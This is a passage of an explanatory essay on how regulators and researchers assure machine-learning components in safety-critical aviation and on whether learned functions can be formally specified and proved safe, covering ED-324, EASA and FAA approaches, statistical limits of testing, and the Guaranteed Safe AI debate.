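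Structural coverage can't fill the gap because a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out. The committee's other concerns included gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of combining a component that is usually right with systems that rely on it always being right.

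An engineer can still trace a requirement to data. If a network has to find runways in haze, a reviewer can ask to see the hazy images in the training and test sets and the error rate on the hazy test images. Like conventional traceability, this would reveal a requirement that developers had overlooked, because the images for it would be missing. But it doesn't reveal behaviour that no requirement calls for, because reviewers can't search a network's weights for such behaviour as they can search code.

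### ED-324, a subset defined by rule

The committee responded with a new standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Like SPARK, it leaves out whatever its designers don't yet know how to assure. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft of August 2025 covers only models trained by supervised learning that don't adapt in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. Developers still have to analyze how each function could fail, and they can't use the standard for functions that this analysis places above Level C (or its equivalents on the ground).

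The restrictions on training make some kinds of evidence possible. If the weights never change after release, the model in service is the one engineers tested. In supervised learning, every example comes with a right answer, so engineers can measure how often the model is wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these answers, and the situations a model meets depend on its own earlier actions, so a fixed test set may represent them poorly. The limit on assurance level reduces the harm if the evidence turns out to be misleading, though it makes nothing easier to check.

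The standard's central concept is the machine-learning constituent. This is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several conventional items, such as a program that prepares camera images and a processor that runs the network. It may also be a small part of one item, such as a network inside an otherwise ordinary program. System engineers write requirements for the constituent as they would for any other component. Development inside the constituent follows a special process until the model is ready for implementation, when the usual software and hardware standards apply again.

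Under this arrangement, airlines, manufacturers and authorities can keep their existing methods for safety assessment, conventional code and hardware, and learn new ones only for the machine-learning constituent. It also prevents a developer from hiding a network inside a larger program and treating it as ordinary code.

The committee has had trouble finishing the standard. SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, when both bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026. They missed that date. EUROCAE (2026), in its annual report for 2025, still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The scope doesn't appear to have widened. SAE and EUROCAE had already planned to leave reinforcement learning to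 a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate report, due in mid-2027, on what the standard lacks for that technique.

### Learning assurance step by step

The process inside the constituent is called learning assurance. EASA, which introduced the term, defines it as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The result should be a model that meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, copes with disturbances and works on inputs it has not seen before. Using the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the steps for something like the helicopter weight estimator would be roughly as follows:

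1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the constituent must achieve, such as a limit on the estimator's average error.
2. **Operating conditions.** They define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work, such as speeds, altitudes and temperatures.
3. **Data.** They set requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labels, check the data against these, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
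4. **Training.** They record the data, software and settings behind every version of the model, so that an auditor can trace an anomaly to its origin.
5. **Model verification.** They measure performance on the independent test data, check the effect of noise and unusual inputs, and estimate how far the results will generalise.
6. **Implementation.** They show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. DO-178C then governs the code.

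EASA and the committee both draw this process as a W. Conventional development is drawn as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other, and learning assurance adds another V for the model. SONNX, the restricted model format, would make the sixth step easier.

Several of these steps call for judgements that are hard to check, such as whether the data are complete. The weight estimator uses 14 measured quantities. If engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, too many for any flight-test programme to cover. They might instead cover every combination of ranges for each pair of quantities. There are 91 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 9,100 in total, and every sample covers 91 of them. A few hundred well-chosen flights could then be enough, but they might miss an error that appears only when three quantities are extreme together.

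Generalisation is easier to put in numbers. Suppose engineers test a finished model on n independent samples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most

measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The runway detector from the monitoring experiment was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. The added margin is 2.6 percentage points, so its true error rate would be below 22.8%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images. The formula also assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the model will process in service. The 2,212 images were synthetic, so the result applies only to synthetic images of the same kind, not to images of real runways.

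Developers can also try to calculate a bound on the error rate from the training data alone. Because training chose the weights to fit those data, the calculation has to allow for every other set of weights that training might have chosen. For large networks, the usual bounds are often above 100%, which makes them useless.

EASA therefore commissioned MLEAP, the research project that followed the ForMuLA study of a wear estimator, to look for practical methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the final report, names the partners as Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They spent two years studying the generalisation of models, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms. Applicants need workable methods in all three areas before they can meet EASA's objectives.

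### EASA's proposals

EASA has been writing guidance ahead of applications. It told a regional conference of regulators that it thinks new guidance is necessary because the behaviour of a learned system may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems (EASA, 2026).

Its framework sorts systems by how much authority they have, on a scale separate from aviation's Levels A to E. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At AI Level 2, it can decide and act under a person's supervision, and at AI Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. Developers need both scales because an AI Level 1 system can still be safety-critical. For example, a display that shows a pilot a false altitude could cause a crash, even though it makes no decisions.

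In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a further proposal to build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

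The proposal's restrictions resemble those of ED-324. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is initially limiting how critical an AI system can be and doesn't permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change, and they must monitor its performance in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse any constituent that contains Level A or B items, and that applicants can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

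EASA is also studying techniques that its first rules exclude. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking before it writes rules. EASA says this version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and AI Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the concept paper, describes two further ideas in it. The paper treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't show which requirement led to an output can at least show that the output occurred under conditions the developers had planned for. This check is useful but much weaker than traceability, since a model can be wrong in the middle of its declared range. The paper also proposes a "net safety benefit". If a system can be shown to make flying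 safer overall, EASA might lower the system's required assurance level by one, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. A warning system that prevents many runway overruns and occasionally gives a false alarm could qualify. The argument is sensible if the benefit is well established, but measuring the benefit requires the same kind of evidence about rare events that makes certification difficult.

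| Document | Learning methods | Limits on use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Supervised, with no adaptation in service | Level C at most | Draft, with a target of 31 December |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised, with no learning in operation | AI Levels 1 and 2, with limited criticality | Responses to comments outstanding in September |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds AI Level 3 | Comments closed in August |

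### The FAA and a cruise-level adviser

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and limits initial approvals to learned AI. The FAA also aims to use existing processes wherever they are adequate and to begin with low-criticality functions. However, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

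The FAA's best-known case is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best cruising altitude to a pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function because a pilot can ignore bad altitude advice with little consequence. The company described the network and its operating conditions, how it collected the data and trained the network, and how the network performed in tests. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions in a particular project.

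Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that applicants can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. The case supports a more modest conclusion. An issue paper settles how an applicant may demonstrate compliance, which is an important step, but it doesn't approve a product for flight, and they don't mention the network being in service. The function was also unusually easy, because Collins already had a conventional algorithm for the task. Its engineers could presumably calculate a reference answer for any input, as ACAS Xu's developers could with their table.

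European approvals have taken longer than expected. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's AI programme manager thought a system to assist a human operator could be certified in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Another article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first case, followed by traffic detection. EASA's account for the September 2026 conference lists its guidance, proposals and research but no approved aircraft system, and it describes AI assistance for aircrew as something people are exploring. The clearest public example of regulatory acceptance is therefore still the agreement about a Level D adviser.

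### How much testing can show

If process and tests are to carry the argument, it matters how much testing can prove. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

If the failure rate λ were 3/T, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who sees none in that time can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/T. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T.

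The next table applies this to aviation's tolerable rates. The last column uses Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running constantly | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
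| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

These rates apply to failures of aircraft functions. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, so a Level B program is not guaranteed to meet 10⁻⁷. The table shows what testing would have to achieve if it were the only evidence.

Butler and Finelli made the general point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One shortcut they examined was to run several independently written programs and take a vote. This would give an extremely low failure rate if the programs failed independently, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the failures are independent enough would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

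Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe about the future. If the observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000, the observer first needs 99,000 hours without a failure. To conclude more than this, the observer must start with more confidence in the software, based on something other than testing, such as evidence about how it was designed.

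Both papers concern conventional software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how the program was produced. It assumes that test conditions match those in service, that someone would notice a failure, and that the software doesn't change. Retraining a model changes the software, so strictly the count should start again with every new version. This is a strong reason to freeze models, and it means that frequent updates require a lot of repeated testing.

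Counting individual outputs instead of hours helps less than it might seem to, because successive outputs are often not independent. A camera network that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 results an hour, so an engineer could collect a billion in little more than three years. But successive images are nearly identical. If the network fails in low sun on a wet runway, it may fail on several hundred images in a row, and these count as only one piece of evidence. For the weight estimator, passing all 2,110 test samples would have shown only that dangerous errors affect fewer than about 1 in 700 estimates, and then only if the samples were independent.

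Simulation could supply three billion hours in about four months, with ten thousand computers each simulating flights at a hundred times normal speed. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers would need to know that the simulator produces rare and dangerous situations about as often as they really occur, and nobody can measure that without a comparable amount of real experience. Simulation is still very good at finding failures, which is how it helped ACAS Xu's developers.

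A fleet can supply 300,000 real hours, but its passengers shouldn't depend on the model while those hours accumulate. Engineers could instead run the model on ordinary flights and record its outputs without acting on them. The blog post about EASA's concept paper reports that EASA would allow such "shadow operations". They work well for an estimator or a detector, whose outputs engineers can compare with what happened, but less well for a controller, because the aircraft doesn't go where the controller would have taken it.

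The limit at Level C fits these figures, because 10⁻⁵ is the strictest rate in the table that a fleet could demonstrate within a reasonable time. SAE and EUROCAE give a different reason for the limit, which is caution about a new technology. But even a regulator who trusted only test evidence about a learned function could, in principle, test a Level C function thoroughly enough.

### Is evidence about process evidence about behaviour?

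The obvious objection to learning assurance is that a team can follow every step and still produce a bad model. Careful records of how engineers chose the data don't reveal what the network will do with the next image. The FAA has raised a form of this objection itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished, deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

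- precision, or how closely outputs agree with the expected values in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of confidence in its outputs
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

An engineer can measure most of these properties on the model itself, whatever process produced it. Sensitivity is similar to the stability that ForMuLA's engineers tried to prove around each test point, so an applicant might meet part of this list with methods from the second view.

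The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has also objected. In Halldale's article, it says that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their processing, and that AI should be certified to the same standards as any other system. Applied strictly, this position would rule out most neural networks.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that conventional certification also rests largely on process. Authorities trust DO-178C mainly because of its record, since Holloway and Graydon found few stated reasons why meeting its objectives should be sufficient. On this argument, requiring direct proof of behaviour from learned functions would hold them to a standard that other software has never met.

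The reply is right about conventional certification, but it leaves out what the reviewers examine. They read the requirements, the design and the code, and each review can find a fault in the software that will fly. For a learned function, reviewers read the requirements, the data and the training records, but not the weights, which are the final and most detailed design.

Conventional software can also be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such programs "possibly perfect". If good evidence makes an authority 99% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, and testing shows that even a faulty version would fail at most once in 100,000 hours, the average failure rate is at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Process evidence can thus support lower failure rates than testing can, because a program without faults won't fail however long it runs. This may partly explain why more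 work on correctness has been associated with fewer accidents.

That argument is much harder to make for a learned function. The runway detector and the weight estimator both made errors in tests. Better data and more careful training would reduce such errors, but hardly anyone expects them to reach zero. SAE and EUROCAE accept this. Their presentation describes a performance-based approach in which developers set thresholds for acceptable error, and a deployed model counts as correct if it meets its requirements. If a model is allowed some errors, the possibility that it has none can't be a reason for confidence in it.

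How much this matters depends on the level. For a Level D adviser, a few thousand hours of representative testing could support the tolerable rate directly, and learning assurance only has to make it credible that the tests were representative. At Level C, the testing is expensive but possible. At Levels A and B, process evidence would have to make up a shortfall of two to four orders of magnitude, for a component that has had no design review and is expected to make some errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for those levels.

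## Is there a specification to prove a learned function against?

Proof could in principle supply the evidence that testing can't provide for functions at Levels A and B, but it requires a specification to prove the function against. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain that formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. They suspect that it may be impossible to write that property for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects.

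### The missing-specification argument

The argument against proving learned functions correct has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof that a function is correct needs a precise statement of what counts as correct.
2. Developers use machine learning mainly where nobody can write down the function they want.
3. The statement is therefore missing exactly where machine learning is most useful.

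The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "write down the function" can mean giving either a method for finding the right answer or a test for whether an answer is right. In chess, nobody can write down a practical method for always finding the best move, but the rules define a win exactly. A learned chess program therefore has a specification, even though nobody could have programmed its choice of moves by hand. For a pedestrian detector, people have neither a method nor a test.

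The second premise also has exceptions. ACAS Xu's developers already had a table of the right advice, and they trained networks to save memory. The argument is strongest for perception, where people can recognise a right answer but can't define it. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that a complete specification of a deep-learning model isn't achievable. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says researchers have struggled to design a general language for stating what a correct network does, because developers build networks from samples rather than specifications.

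People often confuse this problem with another one, which is that nobody has a short description of what a trained network actually does. The two problems can occur separately:

| | Short description of what it does | No short description of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise statement of what it should do** | A sorting program | An ACAS Xu network, with the table as its reference |
| **No precise statement of what it should do** | A ten-leaf decision tree that predicts how long a bearing will last | A pedestrian detector |

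A network's weights describe its behaviour exactly, but the length of that description affects how much work a proof takes. An engineer who understood every weight in a pedestrian detector would still have no definition of "pedestrian" to check the detector against. Similarly, anyone can read a ten-leaf decision tree, but they can't tell from the tree alone whether its predictions are right.

### Where specifications come from

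*SpecRepair* (2021) uses a common definition of a property as a set of inputs and a set of outputs. A network satisfies the property if it maps every input in the first set to an output in the second. For one ACAS Xu property, the inputs are encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and the permitted outputs are all advisories except "clear of conflict". For a pedestrian detector, the input set would be all images that show a pedestrian, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixels.

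Whether engineers can define the two sets depends on where the knowledge comes from.

| Source of the specification | Example | Inputs it can cover | Comparison with SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language or arithmetic | A weighted sum never overflows | All permitted inputs | Same as a Silver proof |
| A reference function | The network gives the same advice as a table | All inputs the reference covers | Similar to Platinum |
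| Physical or domain knowledge | More wear never means a longer predicted life | All inputs, in principle | Similar to Gold |
| A proxy | A tiny change to an image doesn't change the answer | Neighbourhoods of chosen inputs | Similar only in form |
| None | This image shows a pedestrian | None | No counterpart |

The comparison with SPARK is exact for language and arithmetic errors, because inference code is ordinary code and the language standard defines these errors. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* adds that either the model or its implementation can cause such an error. If a sum overflows, the weights may be too large or the programmer may have chosen too small a number type. Either way, engineers don't need to know what the network is for.

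A reference function can define the right answer for every input it covers, which is more than most SPARK projects specify. It can also be an existing program. Suppose engineers train a network f to replace a slow simulation g. They can require that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.01 for every permitted x, and anyone can check a given input by running both. But the network also reproduces g's mistakes. The ACAS Xu table, which served as the reference for the ACAS Xu networks, itself violated one of the properties that researchers had written for those networks.

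**Physical or domain knowledge.** The bearing example requires that f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ shows more wear than x. This compares two inputs, so it doesn't fit *SpecRepair*'s definition directly. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs of a program a hyperproperty, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) applies the idea to networks. An engineer can treat two copies of the network as one larger network with twice as many inputs, and the requirement becomes an ordinary property of that larger network.

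Such requirements resemble the key properties that developers prove at SPARK's Gold level, and a useless system can satisfy both kinds. A lift that never moves will never move with its doors open, and an estimator that always predicts 500 hours never predicts a longer life for a more worn bearing. The knowledge also has to be true of the measurements, not just the bearing. If vibration readings can rise because someone has started a nearby machine, a rise doesn't always mean more wear.

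### Local robustness and run-time errors

Local robustness means that every input within a distance r of a chosen input x₀ gets the same answer. It looks like machine learning's counterpart to the absence of run-time errors, because proving it does not require a definition of, for example, a pedestrian. The same property applies to X-rays, runways and handwritten digits, and a tool can generate a check for each image in a test set.

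The resemblance is misleading, partly because an overflow that breaks the language's rules is always an error, while a change of answer may be correct. At some point, a small change to an image has to turn "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian", or the detector would be useless. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* therefore points out that robustness makes no sense as a requirement for a classifier's entire input domain.

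If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a classifier that never changes its answer when every pixel changes by 0.01 or less must give every image the same answer. Blending a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road in 100 equal steps changes no pixel by more than 0.01 per step, so the classifier must give both photographs the same answer. The same reasoning applies to any two images.

Engineers can therefore demand robustness only around certain inputs, which someone has to choose. For each input, they must judge that everything within r of it should get the same answer. That judgement is a small piece of the specification that local robustness was supposed to make unnecessary.

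A wrong answer can also be robust. If a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, a proof of robustness around that image shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered version. If a person has confirmed that x₀ shows a pedestrian and the network agrees, the proof extends that correct answer to a whole neighbourhood, but the evidence that the answer is correct comes from the person's label.

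The neighbourhoods are small, too. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, a neighbourhood occupies at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. A million test images would raise this to at most 10⁻⁵⁴². Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, so the fraction makes the problem look worse than it is. But a photograph taken one step to the left can easily differ by more than 0.1 in many pixels, and the proof doesn't cover it. With only five inputs, a thousand neighbourhoods of the same width could cover up to 32% of the space.

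Local robustness is better understood as an extension of testing, useful against noise and against people who deliberately alter images.

### Partial specifications

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends that researchers stop looking for complete specifications and instead write down necessary conditions, which every correct model meets but some incorrect models may also meet. SPARK is a good precedent. Chapman and colleagues describe the specification that its tools check as "(partial)", and AdaCore's default for critical software doesn't require a statement of the program's purpose. Anyone who rejects proof for learned functions because their specifications are incomplete would have to reject most SPARK proofs too.

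Partial specifications can also extend test results to untested inputs. Suppose tests confirm a bearing estimator's predictions of 800 hours at a wear reading of 2 and 700 hours at a reading of 3. If a proof shows that the estimate never rises with wear, every estimate between those readings must lie between 700 and 800 hours. If the true life never rises with wear either, no estimate in that range can be wrong by more than 100 hours. The tests are still needed to rule out an estimator that always gives the same answer, since its estimate never rises with wear either.

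This works best when an engineer knows how the answer should change as each input changes. It's hard to find a similar rule for pixels, since making one pixel brighter has no fixed effect on whether an image shows a person. When SPARK developers hadn't proved part of a program, they could still test it against written requirements, and reviewers could read the code. A pedestrian detector has no written requirement to test against and no readable code.

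### Data and other networks as specifications

The 2018 survey suggests deriving specifications from the training examples, for instance by studying how they are scattered across the input space. Taken literally, a set of labelled images is already a precise specification, because it gives the required answer for each image. But an engineer can check it completely by running the network on every image in the set, so no proof is needed. To cover other images, someone has to add a rule for extending the labels. The obvious rule is that nearby images get the same label, which is local robustness again.

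Alternatively, engineers can specify an error rate, such as wrong answers on at most 1% of the images the camera will produce in service. This is sensible, and regulators are moving towards such requirements. However, nobody can write down the full range of images the camera will produce, or how often each kind will occur, so the evidence has to come from samples and all the limits on testing still apply.

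*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network to supply the missing concept. Suppose network f turns camera images into driving commands and network g recognises stop signs. Engineers can then require that whenever g reports a stop sign, f outputs "decelerate". Both networks are mathematical functions, so a tool can try to prove that the requirement holds for all images. Developers could train such specification networks themselves or share them publicly, and the paper suggests regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might provide them.

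An official g would at least give every manufacturer the same standard. But the proof shows only that the two networks agree. If g misses a sign behind a branch, the requirement doesn't apply to that image, and f may accelerate without violating the requirement. Networks trained on similar images may well miss the same signs. Someone also has to show that g is right, which is the original problem, although regulators could examine one shared network more thoroughly than dozens of private ones.

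Engineers can also infer a specification from a system's behaviour, a technique Seshia and colleagues call specification mining. They suggest that a "likely" specification, which need not be exact, may be good enough for testing a learned component. A person still has to decide which parts of the specification to accept, as with the contracts that NASA's Prophecy infers.

### Specifying the whole system

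Seshia and colleagues' main reply is to specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Distance is easy to define, and the requirement doesn't depend on whether the car uses a neural network.

A system-level requirement can even produce a useful requirement for the component. At 20 m/s, the car in the earlier braking example needs 56 metres to stop. If it must stay at least 2 metres from any pedestrian, its perception system has to detect a person standing in its lane by the time they are 58 metres away. Missing that person at 200 metres does no harm, so this requirement separates dangerous errors from harmless ones, which an overall error rate doesn't do.

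The new requirement refers to people and distances, but the network receives pixels. To connect the two, engineers need a model of the environment, the second of the three inputs to verification. A simulator can provide one. It places a virtual pedestrian 58 metres ahead, calculates what the camera would record, runs the network and the controller, and measures the resulting distances. The simulator already stores the pedestrian's position, so nobody has to label the image or define what a pedestrian looks like.

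But the simulation includes only the pedestrians its designers thought to include. If they all walk upright, a successful run gives little evidence about a child crouching to pick up a ball. A proof about the simulated world has the same limit, however many simulated cases it covers. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list all the relevant features of the environment. They propose that designers work out which assumptions the safety argument depends on and have the system check them as it runs.

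John Rushby, whose account of aircraft certification stresses wrong requirements, sees a further difficulty with perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that any interactive system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act well. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds that model, and on what they call the dependability view, nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A precise requirement about distance is of limited help if the car's only estimate of the distance comes from a network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) nevertheless want engineers to concentrate on the whole system. They think attention has wrongly shifted from using AI safely to making AI itself safe.

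### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of system-level specification comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including what people don't know about it.
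- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model lets a specification include requirements about outcomes, such as that nobody gets hurt. Without it, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, such as pixels to steering commands.

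Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Level 3 covers handwritten specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and SPARK's Gold properties would roughly belong there. At Level 4, engineers write the specification in logic but use neural networks to connect human concepts to the physical world. This is close to using specification networks, and engineers would have the same difficulty showing that the networks are right.

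They acknowledge that the upper levels are hard. Suppose that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice that it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because even unlimited data can fit several different sets of preferences.

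Critics often object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
2. The most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems can exist, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models of it to exist too.
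3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third answer is convincing, and it applies equally to tests and monitors. The second is weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct its course as it goes, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything that might go wrong.

A simple formula of theirs shows what the first answer costs. Suppose that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

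(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only about 96.5% for each hour. To guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if the proof is correct, they could justify that number only by comparing the world model with reality, which would take far more observations than anyone could collect.

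Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 m/s, they could cover 8.4 metres in the 2.8 seconds that a car travelling at 10 m/s takes to stop, with the same brakes and delays as before. The proof would fail for almost any trip past people on a pavement. Seshia and colleagues had warned that a model that allows too many behaviours produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If engineers assume that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee then depends on pedestrians staying there.

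### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the most detailed criticism. Its central objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures that put the failure rate of Mars missions at about 50% and software's share of the risk at around 20%. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

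Dickson also argues that the models and data needed for the most important threats are far beyond current science. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, scientists would need to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

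Dickson adds that even a sound proof may be hard to use, because the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, engineers need only the list and a rule for comparing sequences, whereas proving that it refuses every harmful sequence requires a definition of harm, which nobody has. Dickson's objection does apply to the harder guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for, such as limits on how dangerous a newly designed molecule could be.

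Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark had made some of the boldest claims that Dickson criticizes, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. This is also the reasoning behind SPARK. It is a good answer to the complaint that neural networks are hard to analyze, but a poor one to the lack of a specification. Removing pointers from a language or layers from a network doesn't make harm easier to define, because the difficulty comes from features of the world that engineers can't remove.

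Another commenter gave an example in which even the environment is all software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its arrays, and perhaps that it does exactly what its specification requires. To prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a specification that describes every way a series of normal requests could cause trouble in software they have never seen. Programmers can prove that a system does its own job because someone can describe that job, but proving that it causes no harm anywhere would require a description of everything else.

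### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control real systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical safety guarantees.

The plan has since changed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to fund a special team to develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed. Ammann reports in the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (May 2026) that ARIA cancelled this part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding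 for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

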